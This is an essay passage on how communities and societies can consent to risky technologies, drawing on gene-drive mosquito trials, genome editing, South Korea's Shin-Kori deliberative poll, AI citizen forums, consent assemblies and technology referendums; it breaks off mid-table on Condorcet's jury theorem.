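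Researchers can ask each villager for consent to a blood sample, but requiring every villager's consent to a mosquito release would be impractical. Mosquitoes fly into the houses of people who refused, so one refusal would have to stop the release for everyone. Target Malaria therefore sought agreement from the communities at its field sites. It also obtained approval from the national biosafety and environmental agencies and from a research ethics committee. There is no accepted rule for how many villagers must agree before the village counts as having consented, so collective consent is harder to verify than a signature or a ballot.

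On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan, the first release of its kind in Africa, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. One week later the authorities sealed the project's mosquito facilities. On 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all activities and announced that it would destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

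The reasons are unclear. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found none in the official announcement. According to the abstract of Kupferschmidt's report, the government cited a lack of public support, and the raid on the facilities followed a disinformation campaign. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticized the release. The country's military rulers were also pressuring other non-governmental organizations at the time, according to AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025).

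The villages and three official bodies agreed, but within weeks the government called a halt. That decision is poor evidence of what Burkinabè people wanted, because the rulers came to power in a coup in 2022 and didn't put the question to a vote. It is equally hard to say that the villages' agreement should have been decisive. They could reasonably accept a small release of insects that would soon die out, but if the next step had been a gene drive, they would have been accepting it for the whole country and probably for its neighbours.

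The government could stop the project because Target Malaria was moving in small steps. If the team had released a gene drive on 11 August, the order would have come eleven days too late, whether or not the public supported it.

### "Broad societal consensus" on heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that the resulting children can pass the changes on. In December 2015, scientists and ethicists from several countries met in Washington to discuss it. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use the technique on patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

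Part of the organizers' reasoning was that edited genes would be difficult to remove once they had entered the population, and that they wouldn't stay within one country. The organizers accepted that each nation can regulate what happens on its territory, but pointed out that all nations share the human genome. They called for an international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public.

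Requiring the world's agreement was a bold condition, and some later proposals about superintelligent AI have a similar one. But nobody specified how the world would be asked or how anyone could tell that it had agreed, and a forum that discusses the question may have no authority to decide it.

The weakness became obvious in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Critics condemned him for defying an international consensus. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who had helped organize the summit and strongly supported its condition, wondered which consensus they meant. She wrote in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* that some had a political agreement in mind, others a vague scientific one, and only a few the societal consensus of 2015. Because the 2015 condition was about a consensus in favour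 of editing, He Jiankui had less broken an agreement than acted without one.

Others doubted that the world could ever reach the required consensus. *Human genome editing*, a 2020 paper about preventing rogue actors, argues that people's views on altering future generations rest on deep religious and philosophical commitments. If consensus means that everyone agrees about everything, it may never come. The paper instead proposes giving communities a chance to take part and be heard.

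This is more workable, but people can take part without consenting. A broad consensus doesn't have to be unanimous, so a defender could choose a demanding but attainable test, such as large majorities in most countries. Someone would still have to justify the numbers.

Official reports mostly moved away from the condition. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended permitting trials to prevent severe inherited diseases under strict regulation. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, concluded in 2018 that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* notes that these and other reports called for "extensive and inclusive public participation". According to *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a 2018 review, the German Ethics Council noticed a subtle change in opinion, from ruling the technique out while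 its risks were unknown to being prepared to allow it once researchers understood them.

*The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, a 2024 paper, points out that the 2015 requirement for consensus left open whether anyone should use the technique at all. The later rules list conditions that mostly concern how to use it. Under the 2015 rule, public division was enough to block use, but the later rules let regulators authorize trials despite it, provided they have listened to the public.

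The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), by a group of public interest advocates, bioethicists and scientists, called for a "course correction" that would give the public more power. Heritable editing hasn't gone ahead. A third summit declared in 2023 that it was still unacceptable for the time being, and many countries ban it. So far, national laws and scientists' caution have held it back, which a worldwide consensus was supposed to do.

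### From a township to the world

The Bikinians were a clearly bounded group with a recognized leader, and someone had roughly explained the plan to them, but their agreement meant little because they couldn't realistically refuse. The Canadian communities could refuse, partly because NWMO had another site in reserve. If Ignace had said no, Canada would have been inconvenienced but could still have tried to put its waste elsewhere, and nobody could have accused the town's about 1,200 people of coercing the rest of the country.

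That option becomes less available as the group grows. One country can turn down a technology that others adopt, as long as the effects stay abroad. If the effects cross borders, there is no second site, and a refusal protects people only if everyone else respects it. A single country's veto would then bind the whole world, which would recreate Hansson's society of stalemates on a global scale.

Humanity, unlike a nation, has no list of voters and no institutions that can put a question to them. But deciding whom to include is hard for small groups too, as the towns along the fuel route show. A national vote would include those towns. For waste that stays in one country, a nation might be a better group to ask than a township, although the rest of the country could then easily outvote the township. The Canadian process avoided this by asking the people with the most at stake first.

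How long a community gets to decide depends less on its size than on how long the people asking can wait. Used nuclear fuel can sit in pools and heavy containers at power stations for decades, so Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) could give communities fourteen years to decide. The US Navy planned to test atomic bombs at Bikini in the summer of 1946, and it gave the Bikinians less than a month between Commodore Wyatt's visit and their departure. A company racing its competitors is in a position more like the Navy's and is unlikely to wait fourteen years for an answer unless its competitors have to wait too.

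Independent advice should be easier for a nation to get than for a small community, since taxes can pay for it and one good review can be as useful to fifty million people as to a thousand. A large country can't hold a decade of meetings where anyone who cares enough can question the engineers in person, but it could do that for a few hundred of its citizens.

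## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Most people have little reason to study a technology before giving an opinion on it. One voter among forty million will almost never change a result, even after hours of reading about nuclear reactors. If a government promised to follow the verdict of 500 citizens, each of them would have a much better reason to read.

The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll from this idea in the late 1980s. It surveys a random sample of a few hundred people before and after they study and discuss a question, to measure how their views change. The process gives participants something like supported decision-making.

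Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* argues for the method by describing the weaknesses of the alternatives. If technocrats decide alone, they have to use somebody's values, presumably their own. Open meetings attract lobbyists and people with strong feelings. An ordinary poll can reach a fair cross-section of the public, but many of them will never have thought about the question.

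### How a deliberative poll works

Designs vary, but a full one goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers ask a random sample of the population for its opinions and usually test its knowledge of the subject.
2. They invite people from the sample to a meeting, normally for a fee, and check whether those who come resemble those who stay away.
3. Participants read a briefing that supporters and opponents of each option have checked.
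4. They talk in small groups. A moderator stops anyone from dominating but doesn't push the group to agree.
5. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants privately answer the original questions again.
7. A control group that didn't attend answers the same questions at about the same times.

The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the deliberation. Suppose that in a month when electricity prices jump, support for a technology rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 45 percent in the control group. The deliberation then accounts for about 10 of the participants' 15-point increase.

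A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected body that studies an issue over several sessions and makes recommendations. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that large assemblies have about 100 members who meet for around 20 days. Organizers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and hold a lottery among those who volunteer, adjusted so that the members match the population in age, gender and other traits. Members write the recommendations together and can propose options that nobody had offered them. Participants in a deliberative poll choose between fixed answers, but the larger sample and repeated questionnaire make changes in opinion easier to measure.

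### Shin-Kori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to scrap two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The state nuclear company's consortium had finished about 30 percent of the work and spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). Moon's government instead paused the project, set up a commission to consult the public, and said it would follow the result "no matter what".

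The commission kept energy specialists off its own board and let both camps reject candidates they distrusted. It then surveyed 20,006 adults by phone. Of these, 36.6 percent wanted to resume construction, 27.6 percent wanted to stop it for good, and 35.8 percent were undecided. About 6,000 were willing to take part in the deliberation. The commission drew 500 of them to match the full sample's mix of ages, genders and opinions, and 471 stayed to the end.

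According to Participedia, an online archive of public participation projects, participants received a 70-page booklet in which each camp had written a chapter. Half the copies printed the two chapters in reverse order. Outside experts checked the numbers but not the other arguments. There were also 11 online lectures. The camps argued about the booklet for so long that it went out 12 days late, which left participants about two weeks to read it instead of the usual four. About two thirds read all of it.

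They met in the city of Cheonan from 13 to 15 October for four sessions. Three covered the general arguments, safety and the environment, and the economics, and the last was a review. In each session the camps gave presentations, groups of nine or ten people talked for an hour, and each group put one question to each camp. The experts had two minutes to answer, two to rebut the other side and one to reply to the rebuttal.

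*Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 participants were undecided when the weekend began and about 13 when it ended. In the last survey, where everyone had to choose, 59.5 percent were for resuming construction and 40.5 percent for stopping. If nobody had switched sides since the phone survey, people who started out undecided would have favoured resuming by nearly two to one. Support for resuming rose in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

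The same participants were less supportive of nuclear power in general. On long-term policy, 53.2 percent wanted South Korea to use less of it, 35.5 percent wanted no change and 9.7 percent wanted more. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, infers that participants wanted to move away from nuclear power but thought the country couldn't replace it quickly. That position is consistent, but the totals alone don't show how many people held it. They show only that at least 12.7 percent of participants wanted both to finish the two reactors and to reduce nuclear power, because the shares who wanted each, 59.5 and 53.2 percent, add up to 112.7 percent.

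Moon accepted both parts of the verdict. Construction resumed, and the government said it would plan no further reactors. Many of the environmental groups that had campaigned against Shin-Kori said they respected the decision. In 2022 the next president, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned the nuclear phase-out, so the government followed the panel's advice on long-term policy for less than five years. The new reactors should run until 2082, so the panel's advice on construction will affect people who weren't born when it met.

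The process had weaknesses. Nearly all the experts who argued for resuming were nuclear specialists, while half the speakers on the other side were campaigners, party officials and other non-academics. The two sides contradicted each other about cancer rates near power plants and about whether the country needed the electricity, and frustrated participants had no way to tell who was right. An hour split among ten people gives each six minutes, and the groups spent much of that hour drafting their questions. Kwon Young-sun, who studied the discussions at Sogang University, found that people in some of them spoke for less than two minutes on average.

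*A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) notes that the commission excluded people who lived near the plant from the panel as interested parties, though some of them spoke to it. Canada took the opposite approach to its nuclear waste and required the host communities to agree first. Excluding people with a direct interest makes sense for a jury, which is supposed to be impartial, but less so if the panel's answer is supposed to count as consent, because the excluded residents would be the first to suffer in an accident.

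### Company forums on AI

Meta, the company that owns Facebook, has used deliberative polls to ask people about its products. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, to consult nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual worlds.

The two organizations then held a forum on generative AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024). Before the discussion, 49.8 percent of the 393 Americans thought AI had a positive impact, and afterwards slightly more than half did, according to *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, a reworded NBC News story. Social Media Today reports that a majority in each of the four countries had a positive view of AI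 afterwards.

Deliberation can change opinions much more than that. Stanford CDDRL's *National Deliberative Poll® in South Korea Shows Wide Support for Electoral Reform* reports that support for filling more seats in parliament by proportional representation rose from 27 to 70 percent. People may have firmer views about AI than about electoral systems, or the chatbot discussions may have given them less reason to reconsider.

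A second AI forum in October 2024 brought together 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they broadly supported personalized AI, with some limits. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle and other companies in a forum on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), with 503 participants from India and the United States. If about half came from each country, the margin of error for each country is around six percentage points.

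Meta lists the guiding questions of the 2025 forum as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The 2024 forum covered how agents should personalize their service and interact with users. None of these questions is about whether companies should build agents, or how fast. Participants can still object in discussion, but a company that sets such questions will mostly learn how people want a product to work. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to this kind of public input is "very real", but Meta, unlike Moon, has not promised to do whatever the participants decide.

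Governments have asked somewhat broader questions. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, it had 60 randomly selected people spend three weekends discussing what the EU should do about AI. Their report was advisory.

### Which abilities the surveys measure

Deliberative polls are best at measuring understanding, because most of them test what participants know. Kim, Lee and Lim report that average scores in the Shin-Kori case rose from 2.8 to 4.8 to 6.0 over three surveys. Well over half of the gain came before the final weekend, so the booklet and lectures probably taught people more than the discussions did. The test could only cover facts that both camps accepted, so it couldn't show whether participants understood the disputed questions, such as the cancer risk, and those may have mattered more to the decision.

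Organizers can also measure participants' reasoning, although they do so less often. Some researchers read transcripts and score whether speakers give reasons for their demands and respond to counterarguments. Simon Niemeyer and colleagues instead compare participants in pairs, on the premise that two people who agree about which considerations matter should also largely agree about what to do. In the 19 forums they studied, the match between these two kinds of agreement usually improved with deliberation.

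Deliberation may also make the group more coherent. Majority judgments stay consistent if people can be lined up in a suitable order, and a similar condition prevents majorities from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A when voters rank several options. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean found that deliberative polls tended to bring participants closer to the second condition, especially on issues that had received little public attention. People who had learned more also came closer to it. Participants could still disagree about which option was best, as long as they agreed on what the choice was about.

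Appreciation has no comparable test. Shin-Kori participants gave safety an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, but someone can rate safety highly without imagining the evacuation of their own street. Researchers could ask people how likely an accident is to affect the country and how likely it is to affect their own family. A large unexplained gap between the answers would be a warning sign, like the disbelief of the woman with gangrene. For a technology that nobody has lived with, it would be harder to say which answers are realistic.

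Expressing a choice is the easiest ability to check. The number of undecided participants fell by about 90% over the Shin-Kori weekend. Some of those still undecided may have chosen only because the last question required it, which is a reason to report their number separately.

### What everyone else would think

These measurements describe 471 people, while the rest of the country learned much less. Fishkin claims that a deliberative poll shows what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question. A drug trial relies on similar reasoning, because if most of a random sample of patients recover, other patients would probably have recovered too if they had taken the drug. But a deliberative poll doesn't inform people who never took part, just as a trial doesn't cure patients who never took the drug.

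A deliberative poll can also wrongly predict what the public would think after deliberating. Only about 30 percent of the people in the Shin-Kori phone survey were willing to take part, and volunteers may be unusually open to changing their minds. The commission matched participants to the population on age, gender and initial opinion, but it couldn't match them on everything. Every participant also read the same booklet and heard the same experts, so better speakers for the other side might have changed the result. The survey's 3.5-point margin of error doesn't account for that possibility because it measures only chance variation in who was sampled.

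In 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, Japan's government held a deliberative poll on nuclear power. According to PA Times' *Energy Solutions*, support for giving up nuclear power entirely rose from 32.6 percent to 41.1 percent after participants read the background materials, and to 46.7 percent after the discussions. Matsui (2020) compares the two countries in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* and finds that the Japanese sample was far less representative, that the opposing camps had no role in the process, and that the government was much less committed to the outcome.

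The two results are compatible, because the Koreans were deciding about two half-built reactors and the Japanese about a national target for 2030. But they show that an informed public's view of nuclear power depends on the question, the timing and the briefing, so whoever controls those has a good deal of influence over the result.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in the 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts* that even if Fishkin is right about what people would think, this wouldn't give a panel the authority to decide. The panel's views are valuable because its members have learned things that other people haven't, but this also means that other people may no longer share those views. A government that follows the panel asks everyone else to accept a decision whose reasons they have not examined and might reject, which Lafont calls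 blind deference.

In October 2017, ordinary polls showed South Koreans about evenly divided over Shin-Kori, while the panel favoured resuming construction by 19 points. A citizen who opposed the reactors couldn't tell from this result whether they would have changed their mind in Cheonan, since two in five participants still opposed the reactors after the lectures. The citizen also had no way to hold the participants to account for a bad decision, as voters can with a member of parliament, because the participants went home afterwards.

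Some defenders reply that people can defer to a panel without doing so blindly. The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil compare it to trusting well-informed people whose interests you share. Panel members are ordinary citizens with no careers to protect, and outsiders can check how the organizers chose and briefed them. The Korean commission published its minutes and arranged televised debates. This is a good reason to take a panel seriously, but a weaker one if few people are watching, and Kim, Lee and Lim found that the public took little interest in the commission's regional debates. Someone who trusts the panel may also not know why its answer is right, and Lafont thinks citizens need to know this to see a law as their own.

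Another reply is that people already defer to parliaments and regulators, often without paying attention. Lafont answers that voters keep some control over politicians because they can replace them. This is a real advantage over a randomly chosen panel for most laws, but a much smaller one when a decision is irreversible.

The panel could also advise voters and leave the decision to them. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen citizens have studied some ballot measures and written a short statement on each for the official voters' pamphlet. Lafont welcomes uses like this, in which a panel alerts the public to an issue or challenges the majority to think again. But voters who receive the advice don't necessarily gain the understanding behind it. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia recommended a new voting system by 146 votes to 7. The proposal won 57.7 percent in a referendum the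 next year, just short of the 60 percent it needed, and only 39 percent in a second referendum in 2009.

The most direct solution would be to let everybody deliberate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday before elections, on which citizens would be paid $150 to discuss the issues in small groups. South Korea paid each participant 850,000 won, or about $740. Paying all of its roughly 42 million voters that much would cost about 36 trillion won, more than twenty times what the consortium had spent on the reactors. A country might think this worthwhile for a decision it can make only once, but not for many decisions.

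I think Lafont is right that a panel's findings don't give it authority over everyone else. A parliament could grant the panel that authority, which may be a better way to authorize a technology than a minister's approval. Even then, the panel's members could consent only for themselves, like the hundred readers Greenblatt imagined.

### Collective consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", panels that would give consent for the use of personal data and replace many of the tracking requests that websites now show each visitor. Most people accept or reject these requests without reading them. Individual consent also doesn't cover everyone the data affects, such as a friend in the background of a photo.

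A company or regulator would submit a written request explaining what it wants to do with the data and why. A neutral body, such as the national data protection authority, would select members by lot, taking account of their attitudes to privacy as well as their age and gender. Groups with special concerns might get their own assemblies. After hearing from the company and independent experts, the members could accept the request, accept it with conditions or refuse it. Acceptance would need at least 75 percent support. If the technology or the law changed, a new assembly with new members would meet.

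The proposal is a thought experiment that nobody has yet tried. In one imagined case, an assembly lets websites use data to improve their design but forbids experiments with advertising. In another, the assembly refuses to let platforms sell users' old photos to a company that trains AI models, because people who uploaded the photos years earlier couldn't have foreseen this use.

The 75 percent rule is less demanding than it sounds for a citizens' assembly. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which nine tenths of the proposals from such assemblies won more than 70 percent support. But the rule would have been a serious obstacle for Shin-Kori, where neither resuming nor stopping construction came close to 75 percent, so the outcome would have depended on which option needed consent.

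A small assembly can also pass a high threshold by luck. If 70 percent of the population would accept a request after deliberating, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random would still reach 75 percent about one time in six. The proposal requires a company to revise its request after a refusal, but it would also need to limit how often the company can try again, as with repeated votes.

Kyi and colleagues admit that the system would reduce individual choice, and they suggest letting people opt out of an assembly's decision. This is probably the part of the proposal that most makes the result resemble consent, because the assembly would in effect be choosing a default that anyone who disagreed could change. They also compare the assembly to a trade union or an elected parliament, but the public could not vote out people chosen by lot the way workers can vote out their union leaders.

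Opting out is much harder when a change affects everybody. A user could keep their future photos out of a training set, although removing old ones from a finished model is difficult. Nobody could opt out of a self-spreading gene, so a consent assembly on releasing one would lose its main protection for people who disagree, leaving only the 75 percent rule.

### Deliberation with the help of AI

If AI systems could moderate and summarize discussions cheaply, far more people could take part. Stanford already runs online deliberations in which software manages the queue of speakers, which helped Meta consult thousands of people in 32 countries at once.

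Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help groups find common ground. In a 2024 Google DeepMind study, small groups of British people wrote down their opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Members criticized the drafts, and the model revised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The human mediators were other participants, though, so the study doesn't show that the model is better than a professional mediator.

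Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested a more modest kind of help in 2023. About 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun control chatted online in pairs, and in some pairs a language model suggested more polite or more understanding wording for messages. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing participants' positions on guns. This is reassuring for people who worry about manipulation, but a chat between two unbriefed people is very different from a citizens' assembly.

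Summaries are probably riskier than moderation. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg warns that such tools tend to smooth over disagreement and lose unusual views. If 200 out of 10,000 people say that a transport plan would harm one immigrant neighbourhood, the tool might label their concern "community impact" or leave it out of the summary. Participants would struggle to notice the mistake, because nobody can read 10,000 comments. Weinberg suggests showing people how the system classified their contribution and letting them correct it.

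A tool that explains a complicated proposal to each person at their own level could help people understand it. But Weinberg points out that participants given different explanations may argue from different facts. The Korean panel had a single booklet, which both camps had fought over line by line. Nobody could check millions of private explanations that way, although independent testers could examine a sample.

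A few companies, mainly large AI developers and civic technology firms, control most of the systems that would run such discussions. This may not matter much for a debate about a bus route, but if the public were deciding whether to authorize advanced AI, a developer's own model might explain the risks, moderate the debate and report the public's conclusions.

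## Referendums on complex technologies

A referendum can include every eligible voter, so it is the nearest thing to a whole society saying yes or no, but most voters will have studied the question far less than the few people on a deliberative panel would.

### Votes in five countries

| Vote | What voters decided | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Whether to start up a finished nuclear reactor | 64% | 50.5% against |
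| Sweden, March 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power to follow | About 75% | Plan 1: 18.9%; plan 2: 39.1%; plan 3: 38.7% |
| Switzerland, June 1998 | Whether to ban genetically modified animals, among other things | 41% | 66.7% against the ban |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | Whether to keep genetically modified crops off farms for five years | 42% | 55.7% in favour |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Whether a closed nuclear plant should run again if regulators found it safe | 29.5% | 74.2% in favour, but too few votes to pass |
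| United States, November 2026 | 41 local measures on data centers | Varied by town | Voters favoured limits in 40 |

Austria had already built the reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, when voters rejected it. They were voting on whether a law on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which named the plant, should take effect. The no side won by 30,068 votes out of 3.2 million, and the number of blank or invalid ballots was more than twice that margin. In the town of Pregarten, the count was 804 to 800 (Zeinhofer 2020, in *Volksabstimmungen*).

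Many Austrians may have been voting on the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, rather than on a reactor. Kreisky hinted that he might leave office if he lost, saying "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign," according to the museum Haus der Geschichte Österreich. The opposition People's Party had supported nuclear power but turned against the plant. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes how the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition. A conservative who supported nuclear power but disliked Kreisky had a reason to vote no. Kreisky lost the referendum but stayed in office, and he won an absolute majority the next year.

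Sweden's referendum on nuclear power offered voters three plans, none of which would have kept it permanently. Six reactors were running and six more were ready or under construction. Plans 1 and 2 both allowed all twelve to run for their working lives, but Plan 2 added energy saving and more public ownership. Plan 3 would have stopped the expansion and closed the six running reactors within ten years. Parliament took the result as support for completing the twelve reactors and then phasing out nuclear power, and set 2010 as the final date.

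Switzerland's 1998 proposal would also have banned patents on modified animals and plants and the release of modified organisms. Scientists and drug companies campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it. The 2005 proposal covered only farming, and it passed. These results are consistent, since people can accept modified mice in a laboratory but oppose growing modified maize nearby.

The question in Taiwan concerned the Maanshan plant, which had shut down that May. *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (Lee, 2025) reports that 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no. The law also required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, and the proposal fell about 660,000 short. Under this rule, staying home has the same effect on the threshold as voting no. That suits the idea of consent, because silence doesn't count as permission,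 but it also makes the outcome depend on when the vote is held. *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum* (Li, Ho and Chen) attributes the result to voter fatigue, since Taiwan had held a major recall election less than a month before.

Taiwan voted on nuclear power again on 28 November 2026, alongside local elections. Turnout more than doubled, to 62.79 percent, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). The proposal to abolish the government's "nuclear-free homeland" policy passed with about 62 percent of valid votes, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The pro-nuclear side had lost the previous referendum despite receiving 74 percent of the vote.

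The American measures concerned where companies may build the data centers that run AI systems, not AI itself. Voters worried about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. Two others require developers to seek approval first. Grove City, Ohio, for instance, must now hold a vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily.

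### Whether refusals last

A winning "no" can let a technology go ahead, as it did in Switzerland in 1998, so it helps to sort these votes by their effect on the technology rather than by whether "yes" or "no" won.

Some refusals have lasted a long time. Austria's parliament banned nuclear power within six weeks of the vote, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986 discouraged attempts to lift the ban. The constitution now forbids operating a nuclear plant, according to Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The Swiss parliament has repeatedly extended the pause on genetically modified crops, far beyond the five years that voters approved.

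Other refusals didn't last. Sweden dropped its 2010 deadline in 1997, and in 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors. In Taiwan, where voters had failed to pass a proposal but had not legally refused anything, the state power company submitted a plan to restart Maanshan seven months after the vote. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026), so the restart was well under way before anyone voted again.

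Approval in a referendum also doesn't guarantee that a technology will be used. In 2018 Taiwanese voters removed the nuclear phase-out from the electricity law, but two months later the economy minister said there would be no restarts, citing "strong public objection". Even the 2026 result doesn't authorize a restart. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) reports that the cabinet still wants assured safety, a solution for the waste and "social consensus". It is unclear what would demonstrate a consensus if winning a referendum doesn't.

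Sweden is the most direct comparison, because one vote approved both an expansion of nuclear power and its eventual phase-out. Companies had all twelve reactors running by 1985, but six were still running fifteen years after the deadline for closing them.

A company that has spent money on an approved project has a claim against anyone who later changes the rules. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters backed a ban on data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis already had city approval for a 250-megawatt project and says it has spent over $42 million. It sued nine days after the election, arguing that a new rule can't cancel permits it already holds (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). If the court agrees, the city's earlier approval will override the voters' ban for this project.

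Five countries are too few to establish a general rule. Still, these countries later reversed several refusals, while approvals that led to construction were hard to reverse. This fits the theory that a society that refuses a technology can usually change its mind later. But refusals also have lasting consequences. Austria has partly dismantled Zwentendorf, so repealing the ban wouldn't bring back a working reactor.

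### What the voters knew

Election officials don't test whether voters understand a proposal, so the evidence has to come from surveys. In 2018, the year Taiwan voted on its nuclear phase-out law, researchers at National Taiwan University found that roughly four in ten people thought nuclear power was the island's main source of electricity. It supplied about a tenth, and coal supplied far more. Someone who believed this would greatly overestimate how much electricity Taiwan would lose by giving up nuclear power.

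Europeans were not much better informed about genes. In a 1996 survey across the European Union, only about a third of people correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while modified ones do. The survey didn't cover Switzerland, but Swiss voters faced questions about the same science two years later.

These mistakes may not have invalidated the voters' choices. A person can be wrong about tomatoes and still know that they don't want companies to patent animals. On the minimal account of consent, people need to know what they are allowing, and a voter could understand a five-year ban on modified crops without knowing any genetics. The mistake about Taiwan's electricity is more serious because it directly affects how voters judge the disadvantages of each option.

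The wording can also reduce how much voters need to know. In 2025, Taiwan asked voters whether Maanshan should run "once the competent authority has confirmed that there are no safety concerns". They had to decide whether they trusted the regulator and wanted the electricity, but didn't have to judge the risk from the nearby fault line. The 2026 question was worse because it asked whether people supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", which assumes that it would. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, told the Associated Press that the subject hardly came up during the campaign.

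Appreciation is even harder to assess. Votes by people who already live with a technology's effects might offer some evidence. On Orchid Island, which stores Taiwan's low-level nuclear waste, 344 people voted in 2025 to restart the Maanshan nuclear plant and 181 voted against. But turnout was only 12.1 percent, so fewer than one in twelve eligible islanders voted for it.

This evidence doesn't show that the voters lacked capacity, since people can be uninformed without being incapable. But a referendum result can't show whether the people who voted yes understood enough to give informed consent. It also doesn't show their reasons, and a majority may support a conclusion without agreeing on any of the reasons for it, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

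### Endorsements as shortcuts

Voters may not need to know much about a proposal if they know whom to listen to. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing car insurance proposals, most of them long and technical. Insurers, lawyers and consumer groups spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaigns. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, and published the results in 1994 as *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*.

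Lupia asked people about the details of the proposals and about which ones the insurance industry supported. Those who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like those who knew a lot about both. People who knew neither voted differently. Evidently, someone who wanted cheaper insurance could vote much as a well-informed person would by finding out what the insurers wanted and opposing it.

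Patients use shortcuts too. Many agree to an operation mainly because their doctor recommends it, and few people think this makes their consent invalid. A doctor has a duty to the patient, while an insurance company has no such duty to voters, but the shortcut in California still worked because voters only had to understand the insurers' interests.

Lupia's result compares poorly informed voters with well-informed ones, so it can't show whether the well-informed voters were right. In a vote on a technology that nobody understands, people who used the shortcut would be copying someone else's guess. The shortcut also works only if endorsements are about the question on the ballot. In Austria, voters may have learned more from the People's Party's position about its feelings towards Kreisky than about the reactor. An endorsement can also be hard to interpret. If one AI company supports a licensing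 law and another opposes it, the first may be worried about safety, or may hope that the law will keep out smaller competitors.

### The jury theorem

Even voters who know very little could reach a good decision together if their mistakes cancelled out. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance of picking it, and that voters make their mistakes independently.

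Suppose each voter is right 51 percent of the time, barely better than a coin. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.51³, or 0.133, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or 0.382. The total is 0.515, a tiny improvement on one voter. In larger groups the improvement grows:

| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
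|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
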